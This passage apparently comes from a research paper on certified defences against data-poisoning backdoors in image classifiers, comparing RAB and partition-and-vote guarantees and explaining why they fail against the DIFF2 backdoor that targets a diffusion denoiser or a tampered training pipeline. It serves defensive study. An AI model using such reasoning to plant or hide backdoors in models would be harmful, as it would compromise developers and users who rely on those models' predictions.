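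A guarantee that covers only the trigger is therefore a better choice for large, visible patterns. It requires only that the poison not change the model's prediction on the triggered image, and a white square in the corner usually doesn't affect the prediction of a model trained on clean data. RAB gives this kind of guarantee, but for triggers about forty times smaller and without protection against false labels. Partition and vote gives it for any trigger and any labels, but protects only the prediction, not the certifier that this backdoor targets.

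DIFF2's poison acts on the denoiser, so a guarantee that covers it would require the developer to treat the denoiser and the classifier as one model and retrain both for every noisy copy or subset of the data. Fine-tuning a thousand diffusion models might be feasible for small images, but training a thousand from scratch would not be.

All of these certificates also assume that the developer runs the training. A limit on changes to the data does not restrict an attacker who supplies a tampered denoiser or controls the training loss.
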